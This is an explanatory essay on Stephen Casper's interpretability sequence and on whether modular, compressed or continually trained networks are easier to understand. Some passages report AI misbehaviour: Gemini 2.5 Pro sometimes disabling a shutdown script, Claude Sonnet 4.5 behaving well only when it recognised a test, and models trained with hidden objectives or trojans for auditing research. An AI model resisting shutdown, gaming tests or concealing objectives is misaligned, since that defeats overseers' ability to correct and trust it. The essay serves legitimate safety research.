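# Stephen Casper on continual learning, modularity, compression and brains as routes to interpretability

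## What Casper claimed and the standard he set

Interpretability is the effort to explain in human terms what an AI system computes. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that it has close ties to research on five other subjects: inputs that fool neural networks, learning new tasks without losing old ones, networks made of specialised parts, making networks smaller, and biological brains. He thought that studying the overlaps could lead to new insights and better tools for interpretability.

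Casper makes the argument in part 10 of *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), a series of twelve posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He published the introduction on 9 February 2023 and a closing summary two weeks later, and added three more parts by March 2025. Part 10 gives a paragraph or two to each of four subjects and leaves out inputs that fool networks, which part 9 covers. For most of the detail, Casper refers readers to *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey he co-wrote that covers more than 300 works.

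A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. A large network has billions of weights, and none is labeled with what it does. The network's designers know all the arithmetic but may still not know why it classifies one picture as a dog and another as a wolf.

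Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. Researchers use intrinsic methods before or during training to make a network easier to understand, for example by training it so that each neuron has only a few connections. They use post hoc methods to study a network after training, for example by searching for the images that most strongly activate a given neuron. Much interpretability work in AI safety is post hoc and mechanistic, meaning that researchers try to identify the algorithms that a trained network's internal parts carry out. They often look for circuits, which are small sets of neurons and weights that together perform one task.

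### Usefulness as the test

An explanation of a network can sound right and be wrong, and nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. Casper took up this problem in part 3. His standard, called the engineering criterion here, was that an interpretation is good to the extent that it helps someone do a useful task, and does so competitively with other methods. Competitiveness matters because an interpretability tool adds nothing if an engineer could find the same fault faster by reading through the network's mistakes on test data.

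His example is a neuron in an image classifier. A researcher generates the picture that most excites the neuron, and it looks like a dog. At this point "dog neuron" is a hypothesis, though Casper complains that researchers often stop here and treat it as a result. Next the researcher runs photographs through the network and sees that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. That is a test, but a weak one, because a neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something much more complicated. Finally the researcher deletes the neuron. The network can no longer recognise dogs, even in kinds of pictures unlike its training data, and does as well as before on everything else. Only now is Casper satisfied. (By the letter of his own criterion he perhaps shouldn't be: the example contains no rival method, and retraining the network on mislabelled dogs might have done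 the same job.)

Casper lists three kinds of task that would count as useful:

- Predicting how a system will behave on new kinds of input. A researcher might design an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to cause an error, or discover a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the network and that a particular trigger sets off.
- Controlling a system by editing it, for instance by removing a trojan cleanly.
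- Abandoning the system for a simpler one that the researcher has reverse-engineered from it, such as a decision tree or a short program.

Casper checked the field against his standard by looking at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. In his view, none of the four tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. Four papers is a small sample, and one of them was theoretical and did not aim to build a tool. He also criticized an earlier paper of his own, which had judged groupings of neurons only by proxy measures.

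When Daniel Filan, a former colleague, interviewed him in May 2023, Casper said he wanted a mix of basic science and engineering. He stressed engineering for three reasons. Powerful AI might arrive soon. Most interpretability work in AI safety already leaned towards basic understanding, and he wanted to correct the balance. Applications also show more directly than exploration whether a field is making progress.

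### The trojan benchmark

Casper could point to a test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tampered with a small share of the training images to plant twelve trojans in ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They then measured how well interpretability tools helped people find the trojans. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar's coat spread over the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of the images the researchers tried, while the objects worked on only 31 to 43 per cent.

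Most interpretability tools explain how a network handles pictures that the user already has, so they cannot reveal a trigger that appears in none of them. The team therefore tested nine feature synthesis methods, which build an image from scratch to push the network towards a chosen answer. If a fork triggers the answer "cicada", for example, an image built to produce that answer should contain something like a fork. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

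People averaged below 50 per cent correct with every method, and all the methods were poor at revealing the style triggers. The task was also easier than real debugging. The tools started from the wrong answer that the trojan produced, which an engineer hunting for an unknown fault would not have, and people picked the true trigger from eight choices. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. But because they tested only twelve trojans and used one survey format, they do not treat failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool has no value.

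Two of the detailed results are relevant to part 10. The best methods all came from research on adversarial attacks, which supports at least one of Casper's five links by his own standard. Pictures of the internal neurons most closely tied to the wrong answer also helped people less than pictures of the output neuron. The researchers attributed this to networks recognising a feature through many neurons at once, and to internal neurons also responding to much that is unrelated to the trigger. A network with properly specialised parts might reduce that difficulty. But the benchmark included no such network and tested only post hoc tools, so it provides no evidence about continual learning, modularity, compression or brains.

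Casper relies on one result more than the evidence warrants. The group that saw all nine methods' images scored highest, and in part 11 of the sequence he calls this an excellent example of several tools beating one. But he and his co-authors report in the paper that the margin was not statistically significant.

All this is early work on image classifiers, and researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models. For Anthropic's *AuditBench*, researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them using 13 different combinations of tools. The tools that worked best overall only prompted the model from outside. Tools that look inside the model could help, but mainly on the easier targets, and tools that found accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's investigation.

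### The links among the six fields

Part 10 uses a few more terms. Adversarial robustness is resistance to adversarial examples. Continual learning means learning new tasks without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities when a network is trained on something new. A module is a group of neurons or weights that specialises in one kind of input or task. Designers can build the separation between modules into the architecture (hard modularity) or encourage it during training among parts that stay connected (soft modularity). Frivolous units are neurons or weights that duplicate others or do nothing useful. Compression makes a network smaller with little loss of performance, often by pruning (removing weights or neurons).

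Casper gives these links very different amounts of support.

| Link | What part 10 offers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and adversarial examples | A reference back to part 9 | Argued at length there |
| Interpretability and continual learning | Some methods make weights or neurons specialise by task, which gives them a natural interpretation | Argued from how the methods work |
| Interpretability and modularity | Distinct, specialised parts are easier to interpret | Argued from how engineers build systems |
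| Interpretability and compression | Fewer parts make circuits simpler, and each field can guide the other | Argued, with examples in both directions |
| Modularity and continual learning | A form of soft modularity helped a network keep old tasks | Noted, with one study |
| Compression, modularity and continual learning | Frivolous units are useless modules that new tasks could take over | Noted, without a study |
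| Brains and adversarial robustness | Networks modelled on the visual cortex resist attack better, and robust networks model the cortex better | Noted, with studies in both directions |
| Brains and continual learning, modularity and compression | Brains learn continually, have specialised regions and contain much redundancy | Noted |

Casper draws a direct link between eleven of the fifteen possible pairs of the six fields. Three of the missing pairs join adversarial examples to continual learning, modularity and compression. The fourth, interpretability and brains, is a more awkward gap. His paragraph on brains never argues that a brain-like network is easier to understand. A reader can reach that conclusion only by combining the claim that brain-like networks are more robust with the claim in part 9 that robust networks are more interpretable.

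Several of the links also depend on one idea, that a part with one job is easier to describe than a part with many. This is why continual learning, modularity and, to a lesser degree, compression are supposed to help. If the idea were false, or true but of no practical use, all three links would be weaker. This overlap makes the consistency of the connections, which Casper calls "almost uncanny" in part 11, less surprising. The link to continual learning was also more a proposal than a finding when he wrote. Räuker and colleagues concede that researchers had not been developing continual learning methods with interpretation in mind.

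Casper concludes that research across the six fields is much sparser than research within each of them, so more work on the connections may be highly valuable. He admits that his knowledge of the wider machine learning and neuroscience fields is limited, and suspects that he has missed other connections. He names dataset distillation (condensing a large training set into a small synthetic one) as a candidate, but says he doesn't know what the connection is.

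### Where the idea ranks, and what Casper wrote later

In part 11, Casper sets out what researchers should do next. He classes work at the intersections as exploratory research that builds conceptual foundations, which he thinks is useful but says does not replace engineering and should not dominate. He puts benchmarks first in his list, along with tests on systems in real use. He is most enthusiastic about studying how existing tools combine, which indirectly brings the other fields back in. For example, he did not know, and wanted someone to find out, how interpretable a modular network would be after adversarial training, with neurons in the same layer competing to be active, and with elastic weight consolidation, a continual-learning method that protects the weights old tasks depend on.

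By October 2024, in part 14, he had turned the engineering criterion into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification: researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
2. Basic science: they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they do a useful kind of task, but in a toy setting or on a case chosen because it was easy.
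4. Useful engineering: they do a useful task better than other machine learning techniques can, or in a way that nothing else offers.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool is useful in a way that reduces risk more than it advances what AI can do.

The engineering criterion of 2023 corresponds to the fourth tier. Casper judged that researchers had barely reached it. His best example was 2023 work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to skilled human players. He thought nobody had reached the fifth tier, which sets a higher standard. Its main idea was already in part 11, where he asked safety researchers to judge their work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. His worry had grown since then, and he now wondered whether he should have spent less time on the failures of mechanistic interpretability and more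 on what would happen if it succeeded.

Casper applied the same standard to other people's work. *EIS XIII* (2024) is his response to an Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split another network's activity into separate, more readable features. He called the experiments brilliant but said the paper fell short of his expectations. In the comments he explained that the researchers had not decided in advance which changes to the model they would try to make, and had not compared their edits with what ordinary techniques could do. Part 15 of the series, from March 2025, has a more hopeful title, "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

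Casper hardly returned to the claim about the five fields. The summary in part 12 repeats it in two sentences, and part 14 doesn't mention it. But the importance he gave to technical work in general did change. Six days after part 15, he published a post that recast AI safety as a never-ending problem for institutions. In replies to readers, he wrote that people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), and that many in AI safety, including most who work on interpretability, acted as if solving the technical problem would be enough. He said he was speaking mainly to the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness.

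## Designing readable networks or analysing finished ones

Most of the methods Casper wants interpretability researchers to borrow from other fields have to be used before a network is finished. Modular architectures, continual-learning methods and adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them) all change how developers build or train a network. Most interpretability work in AI safety is instead post hoc, analysing networks that are already trained. So the value of the connections Casper draws depends partly on a wider dispute over whether to build networks that people can understand or get better at analysing existing ones.

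### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model a black box if its workings are secret or too complicated to follow. Researchers often explained such a model by fitting a second, simpler one to its outputs and using that as the explanation. Rudin objects that if the simpler model always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If they sometimes disagree, some of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant or a patient can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

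Rudin also denied that accuracy requires complexity, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. She compared it with a short list of rules that an algorithm had learned from the records of defendants in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge can check it by hand. Rudin expected such cases to be common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She suggested that regulators forbid black boxes for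 certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

This argument is hard to rebut for bail decisions, but it is much less clear what follows for a model that writes software or holds a conversation, since nobody has a list of rules that can do either. Rudin thought readable design could work beyond tables, and pointed to image classifiers that justify an answer by matching parts of a picture to learned examples. But a network with readable parts built in can also mislead. Räuker and colleagues cite studies in which self-explaining models gave explanations that didn't match how they had reached their answers, or that adversarial examples could corrupt. They also describe a problem with bottleneck networks, which first score a set of human-named concepts (the colour of a bird's wing, say) and then classify the picture from those scores alone. The scores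 can still carry information that the concept names don't cover. So a label that designers build in is still a hypothesis about what that part of the network represents, as the label "dog neuron" was.

Rudin's logical objection doesn't apply directly to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study the network itself and not a stand-in for it. It does apply to some of their tools, such as sparse autoencoders, because rewriting a network's activity as separate features loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers made GPT-4 run on activity rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Those features therefore don't explain all of GPT-4.

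### Casper's narrower complaint

Casper cites Rudin in part 5 of his sequence, but he asks for less than she does. He wants safety researchers to do more intrinsic work and combine it with post hoc analysis, which he never suggests giving up. He is bothered that, with a few exceptions, the safety community hardly does intrinsic work at all. He suspects this is because the small field inherited the habits of the few people who started it and lacks benchmarks for rewarding results.

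Casper's argument is partly practical. Modular architectures, pruning, adversarial training and some kinds of regularisation (adding penalties during training that favour simpler solutions) are easy to implement, but researchers had rarely studied them together with post hoc tools. Because intrinsic and post hoc methods act at different stages, they are unlikely to interfere with each other. Casper writes that combining the two "almost always works well", which is more than his evidence supports. In the survey, he and his co-authors wrote only that almost any intrinsic method could be used with almost any post hoc one, and that they knew of no thorough study of the interactions.

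To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher has to guess what algorithm it is running and then test the guess. Casper thinks the testing may be manageable but the guessing is hard, because it amounts to writing a program that does what the network does, or translating the network into one. In the successes so far, the networks did simple things and a person supplied the program. He borrows Rudin's point that nobody should train a network for a task if a person can easily write a program for it. Casper argues that software will have to generate the guesses for complicated behaviour, and that more readable networks may make this easier.

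One reader objected that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that later solved real ones. Casper accepted the general point but replied that he saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering after six years of research on circuits.

To illustrate the difficulty, Casper pointed out that software could only partly automate translation between programming languages, even from Python to Java. Language models have since become much better at this, but his contrast still holds because Python and Java, unlike a table of weights, are readable to begin with. Progress in AI could also weaken his conclusion, since a readable design matters less if AI systems become good enough at generating and testing explanations of ordinary networks. Casper had no experiment showing that a readable design matters now, and said only that it "may be helpful".

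### The case for studying models as they come

Safety researchers worry most about large commercial models, which developers train for performance. Researchers can use tools for analysing finished models on them now, without having to persuade a company to start again with a different design.

There is also a scientific reason to study what ordinary training produces, which is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (adding on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2). People would do this by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, a way of representing numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Someone who builds a network around concepts people already have could miss such a method or prevent the network from finding it. This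 is a stronger objection to bottleneck networks than to pruning or modularity, which don't specify what concepts a network uses.

The review also lists several alternatives to purely post hoc work. It says that training a model purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards "may not be optimal" for anyone who wants it to be both capable and interpretable. Developers could instead force a network's internal activity into a discrete code, for example, or allow only a few neurons in a layer to be active at once. Casper is one of the review's 29 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every view in it. Still, it is hard to find a researcher in this literature who thinks intrinsic work is a mistake. The disagreement is more about which work to prioritise next.

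Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) why the team had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a version that researchers can test on current models, and uses whatever method works.

His leading example comes from Anthropic. Shortly before releasing its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded how its internal activity differed between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent, according to *A Pragmatic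 Vision for Interpretability*, the post that Nanda and seven colleagues published alongside the talk. This useful task required access to the model's internals, but very little understanding of them and no change to the model's design.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was more mixed. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. This is a small piece of evidence against assuming that more readable systems are also more robust.

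Nanda and his colleagues also prefer to start in settings that resemble future systems, and they want a stronger justification for projects that use toy models or very small language models. Researchers with a new readable architecture will usually have to start with such models, because nobody trains a frontier model with an untested design. So although the pragmatic approach is neutral about methods, intrinsic work has to meet a higher burden of proof.

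### What the post hoc tools have found

Audits, in which one group of researchers hides something in a model and another group looks for it, are the easiest way to judge whether post hoc tools meet Casper's engineering criterion. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a secret objective, which was to please the automated systems that score answers during training, including by exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, clever prompting and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't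 show how much the internals contributed.

Anthropic's AuditBench allows a cleaner comparison, because the investigating AI agent could always chat with the model and only its extra tools varied. The agent found the hidden behaviour about 37 per cent of the time with chat alone, and more than half the time with either of the two best tools. The measure was fairly generous, since the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be correct.

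Both of those tools were black-box: they used only the model's inputs and outputs. One had the model write messages as if it were the user. The researchers had trained some models to be enthusiastic towards people from Anthropic and normal with everyone else, which is hard to notice in ordinary conversation. With this tool, such a model wrote messages that mentioned working at Anthropic, then responded enthusiastically when the agent sent them back.

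The best tool for looking inside the models was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On one group of models, it beat chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours. For hidden opposition to AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 0 to 88 per cent. Some of the weak results for other tools were also due to the agent, which often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting, and followed false leads. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

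AuditBench offers a hint in favour of thinking about interpretability before training ends, because a choice made during training changed what an auditor could find later. All 56 models started from the same ordinary language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but some learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The models trained on documents were substantially easier to audit. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers varied how they planted the behaviour and not how readable the network was.

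Black-box methods may not keep their lead. In one of the 2025 investigations that Nanda's team describes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team tested this explanation by stating the priority clearly, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internals. But this approach works only as long as a model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

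Jack Lindsey, who wrote the update for Anthropic's interpretability team, gives this as a reason to improve methods for directly inspecting a model's internal activity. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If Lindsey is right about the trend, looking inside models becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for both post hoc tools and readable designs. An 18-month deadline favours the tools, because they don't require a new kind of model.

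### The price of a readable network

The main objection to readable designs is that they may not be competitive enough for anyone to adopt. Casper's own survey gives the example of the capsule network, in which groups of neurons each represent one feature through their combined activity. Capsule networks do very well at recognising handwritten digits and are interpretable in ways that standard image networks are not, but they need more weights to match those networks' performance. As of 2022, nobody had made them competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, let alone on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. Räuker and colleagues add that success on very simple tasks is worth little in any case, since a simpler model that isn't a neural network can sometimes do them just as well.

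They warn of "value erosion", in which developers pass over safer and more interpretable methods for more competitive ones. A method can be less competitive because it is less accurate, needs more computing power or fits badly with widely used software. This is a prediction about incentives, and the survey gives no case of a developer turning down a readable design that worked. There is better support for the claim that interpretable designs perform worse. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train networks with interpretable activity have fallen short on performance. These attempts have also failed to eliminate superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them, so the gain in readability was only partial.

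Post hoc analysis also takes a lot of compute. At each layer that researchers study, a sparse autoencoder typically has more parameters than the model itself, and the compute needed rises as models grow. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that designing a model to be easy to decompose could spare developers a second round of computation to take it apart after training. They also mention fine-tuning an ordinary trained model (training it a little further) to make it more interpretable. This would take less compute than training a new model from scratch, and it falls between designing a readable model and analysing a finished one.

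Casper argues that researchers don't have to choose between intrinsic and post hoc methods. The survey compares interpretability with image classification in the 2010s, when a combination of advances raised accuracy on ImageNet. Even when a network divides neatly into parts, someone still has to describe what each part does and check the description, so intrinsic methods leave plenty of post hoc work. I think this argument is right about research but less convincing about deployment.

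A developer can study many designs but has to choose one for each model. If a readable design lowers performance, adding post hoc tools doesn't restore the lost performance.

### Where the positions part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Casper's proposal depends on networks being easier to understand when they have specialised parts, fewer parts or a closer resemblance to brains. That is plausible, but leaky bottlenecks and persistent superposition are good reasons to measure it rather than infer it from the design. The loss of performance also has to be small in models that people would use, and a good result on a small task reveals little about that, as capsule networks show.

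The gain in understanding then has to help someone do a real task. For bail decisions, Rudin can already point to a rule list that a judge can check. For language models, researchers could plant the same hidden behaviour in an ordinary model and in a more readable one of about equal ability. They could then give auditors the same tools and time, and count how often they find the behaviour in each model. Neither the 2025 auditing game nor AuditBench included such a comparison. To meet Casper's standard, auditors of the readable model would also have to do better than auditors who only prompt the ordinary one, since prompting did best on AuditBench.

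## Do specialised parts make a network easier to understand?

A network that learns to recognise birds and then trains on cars can lose its ability to recognise birds. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because ordinary training changes whichever weights reduce the errors on cars, including weights the network needs for birds. Researchers use three kinds of methods to prevent it. Replay mixes some of the old bird pictures, or generated substitutes, in with the cars. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for birds. Parameter isolation reserves separate weights or neurons for each task, sometimes by adding neurons when a new task arrives.

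Among continual learning methods, Casper counts only regularisation and parameter isolation as interpretability tools. These two methods push particular weights or neurons towards particular tasks, so an engineer can label each part by the task it serves. Replay amounts to training on old and new tasks together, so any weight can serve both.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a regularisation method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They start from Bayes' rule, which for two independent sets of data gives

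log p(θ | D) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

θ stands for all the network's weights, D_A and D_B for the data from tasks A and B, and D for both datasets together. The first term on the right is the network's loss (its error) on task B with the sign reversed. The next term is the probability of the weights given task A's data, and it contains everything the network learned from A. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training.

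Nobody can compute the probability given task A exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value at the end of task A. The curve is narrow for weights that matter a lot to A and wide for the rest. Since the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, training on task B comes down to minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

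L_B(θ) is the loss on task B alone. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value after task A. Fᵢ, an entry in the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the loss on A rises as weight i moves away from θ*_A,i. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In effect, a spring ties each weight to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

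Take a network with only two weights. After task A both equal 1, with F₁ = 10, F₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1. Task B's loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), so B alone would pull both weights to 0. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

- For the first weight, θ₁ + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0, so θ₁ = 10/11, or about 0.91.
- For the second, θ₂ + 0.1(θ₂ − 1) = 0, so θ₂ = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

The first weight has hardly moved and "belongs" to task A. The second has moved most of the way to 0, the best value for task B, and belongs to B. An engineer gets these labels with almost no extra work, because the method has to compute the F values anyway.

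The label identifies the task a weight serves but not what the weight computes. If task A is recognising birds, the first weight might help to detect beaks, blue sky or a photographer's watermark, and F₁ could be 10 in all three cases. The label therefore doesn't help an engineer work out whether the network will fail on birds photographed indoors.

The division is also less clean in real networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made several tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels differently for each task, with the same scrambling applied to every image in a task. When two tasks differed only in an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, the network relied on much the same weights for both. When they differed over nearly the whole image, it used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output. EWC therefore separates tasks only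 where they differ. Räuker and colleagues allow for this by describing each weight as a partial member of several task-defined modules.

A low F value can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on the video game Breakout, then added random noise only to combinations of weights that, by the F estimates, had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell about as much as it did when they simply added less noise to the important weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights don't matter. This is a serious problem for engineers editing the network, because they most want to know which weights are safe to change.

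EWC prevents forgetting reasonably well. On ten Atari games learned in sequence, a network with ordinary training never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it scored below ten separate networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, though EWC made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

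### Masks that divide a network among tasks

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) divide a network more sharply in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*. For each task, the network learns a mask that multiplies each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1. A steep function pushes these numbers close to 0 or 1, so the finished mask is nearly a list of the neurons that the task uses.

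The masks then protect old tasks. When a later task would change the weight between two neurons, training first multiplies the change by 1 − min(a, b), where a and b are the highest mask values that the two neurons had on any earlier task. The weight therefore stays fixed if both values were 1 and can change freely if either neuron was unused. Training also penalises the use of neurons that no earlier task uses, but not the reuse of old ones, which leaves room for later tasks.

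Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order and repeated this ten times. They scored forgetting on a scale where 0 means doing as well as a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 means guessing. After eight tasks, the masks scored −0.06, EWC −0.25 and plain training −0.66. The next-best method, which gives each task its own column of weights, scored −0.11. Dividing up the network improved performance in this study, which is why Casper cites it as a link between modularity and continual learning. He classes the method as soft modularity because the neurons stay in one connected network. Serrà and colleagues call their attention mechanism "hard" because the masks are almost all-or-nothing.

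The masks let a researcher see how much of the network each task occupies and how many of that task's weights later tasks reuse. But the network needs a task label, so the modules follow boundaries that people drew between datasets. One of the eight tasks has 100 classes of object, and a module that handles all of them is not simple. Deleting the neurons that only one task uses should remove that task cleanly, which would be a useful edit by Casper's standard. The experiments, however, study forgetting and compression rather than this kind of edit.

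Researchers did not design continual learning methods for interpretation, as the survey acknowledges, and their original reason for developing them has since weakened. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a blog post, argues that large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks researchers studied earlier. Language models go through several very different stages of training, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. If developers no longer need to protect individual weights, they won't get specialised weights as a by-product, and someone will have to create them specifically for interpretability. Fine-tuning that confines its changes to a small set of weights is a partial exception. Developers use it mainly for efficiency, but it also leaves the network with a part whose origin is known.

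### Built-in modules and modules found afterwards

Designers can also aim for modules directly. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) writes the general form of a modular network as f(x) = g(r(x)), where the router r selects which modules process the input x, and g combines their outputs. Many language models have a hard modular design called a mixture of experts, in which each word activates only a few of many sub-networks. Developers adopted it because it makes a model larger without making it slower. For soft modularity, designers can make the modules compete for information or penalise the links between them.

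Post hoc partitioning would be more convenient than either, because researchers could apply it to any trained network. They group neurons by the weights between them or by the inputs and outputs each neuron is associated with. Casper worked on one such method, described in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which treats a network as a graph, divides the graph into clusters and tests statistically whether the clusters perform different subtasks. But Räuker and colleagues report that partitioning has had "very limited success" in dividing networks into many meaningful parts.

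One reason may be that a network has no single correct division. Lange and colleagues, in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that grouping neurons by the information they receive and grouping them by their effect on the output gave largely different clusters. Another is that ordinary networks are simply tangled. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this with the formula

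C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Splitting a layer into two clusters at random keeps half of the connection strength within clusters (C = 0.5). On an ordinary image classifier, a clustering algorithm raised C to only about 0.6, so some 40 per cent of the connection strength still ran between clusters.

### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be modular, usually with four clusters, by rewarding a high C alongside good performance. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided. Golechha has since withdrawn an earlier paper on the method, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), and the 2025 paper makes more cautious claims.

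The researchers tested what each cluster did by running the network with only that cluster switched on, and then with only that cluster switched off. In one modular image classifier, a single cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters from an ordinary classifier specialised in particular classes too. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, clusters usually couldn't handle an example alone, whether or not the model had been trained for modularity. In a version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised, and the ordinary model did better than the modular one.

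The modular image classifier did have smaller circuits, so a researcher looking for the neurons behind a particular answer would have fewer to search. This could save a lot of work, but it would count under the engineering criterion only if it helped someone predict a failure, edit the network or replace it with something simpler.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) helps to explain why separate wiring did so little. Béna and Goodman built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, and gave each half one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore have specialised in its own digit, and needed to send the other only whether that digit was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the halves from one in each direction to all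 10,000.

They measured specialisation in three ways: how well each half could identify each digit after a little retraining, which half contained the weights most useful for each digit, and how steady a half's activity stayed when only the other digit changed. All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became sparser. But the retraining and activity measures started to rise only below about 1 per cent of the possible connections, and the weight measure didn't rise much until below about 11 per cent. At roughly 18 per cent, the network's structure was still highly modular, but the halves showed little or no specialisation.

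These were tiny networks solving one puzzle, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the halves mostly didn't specialise even though the task made specialisation easy, which casts some doubt on inferring a network's functions from its wiring.

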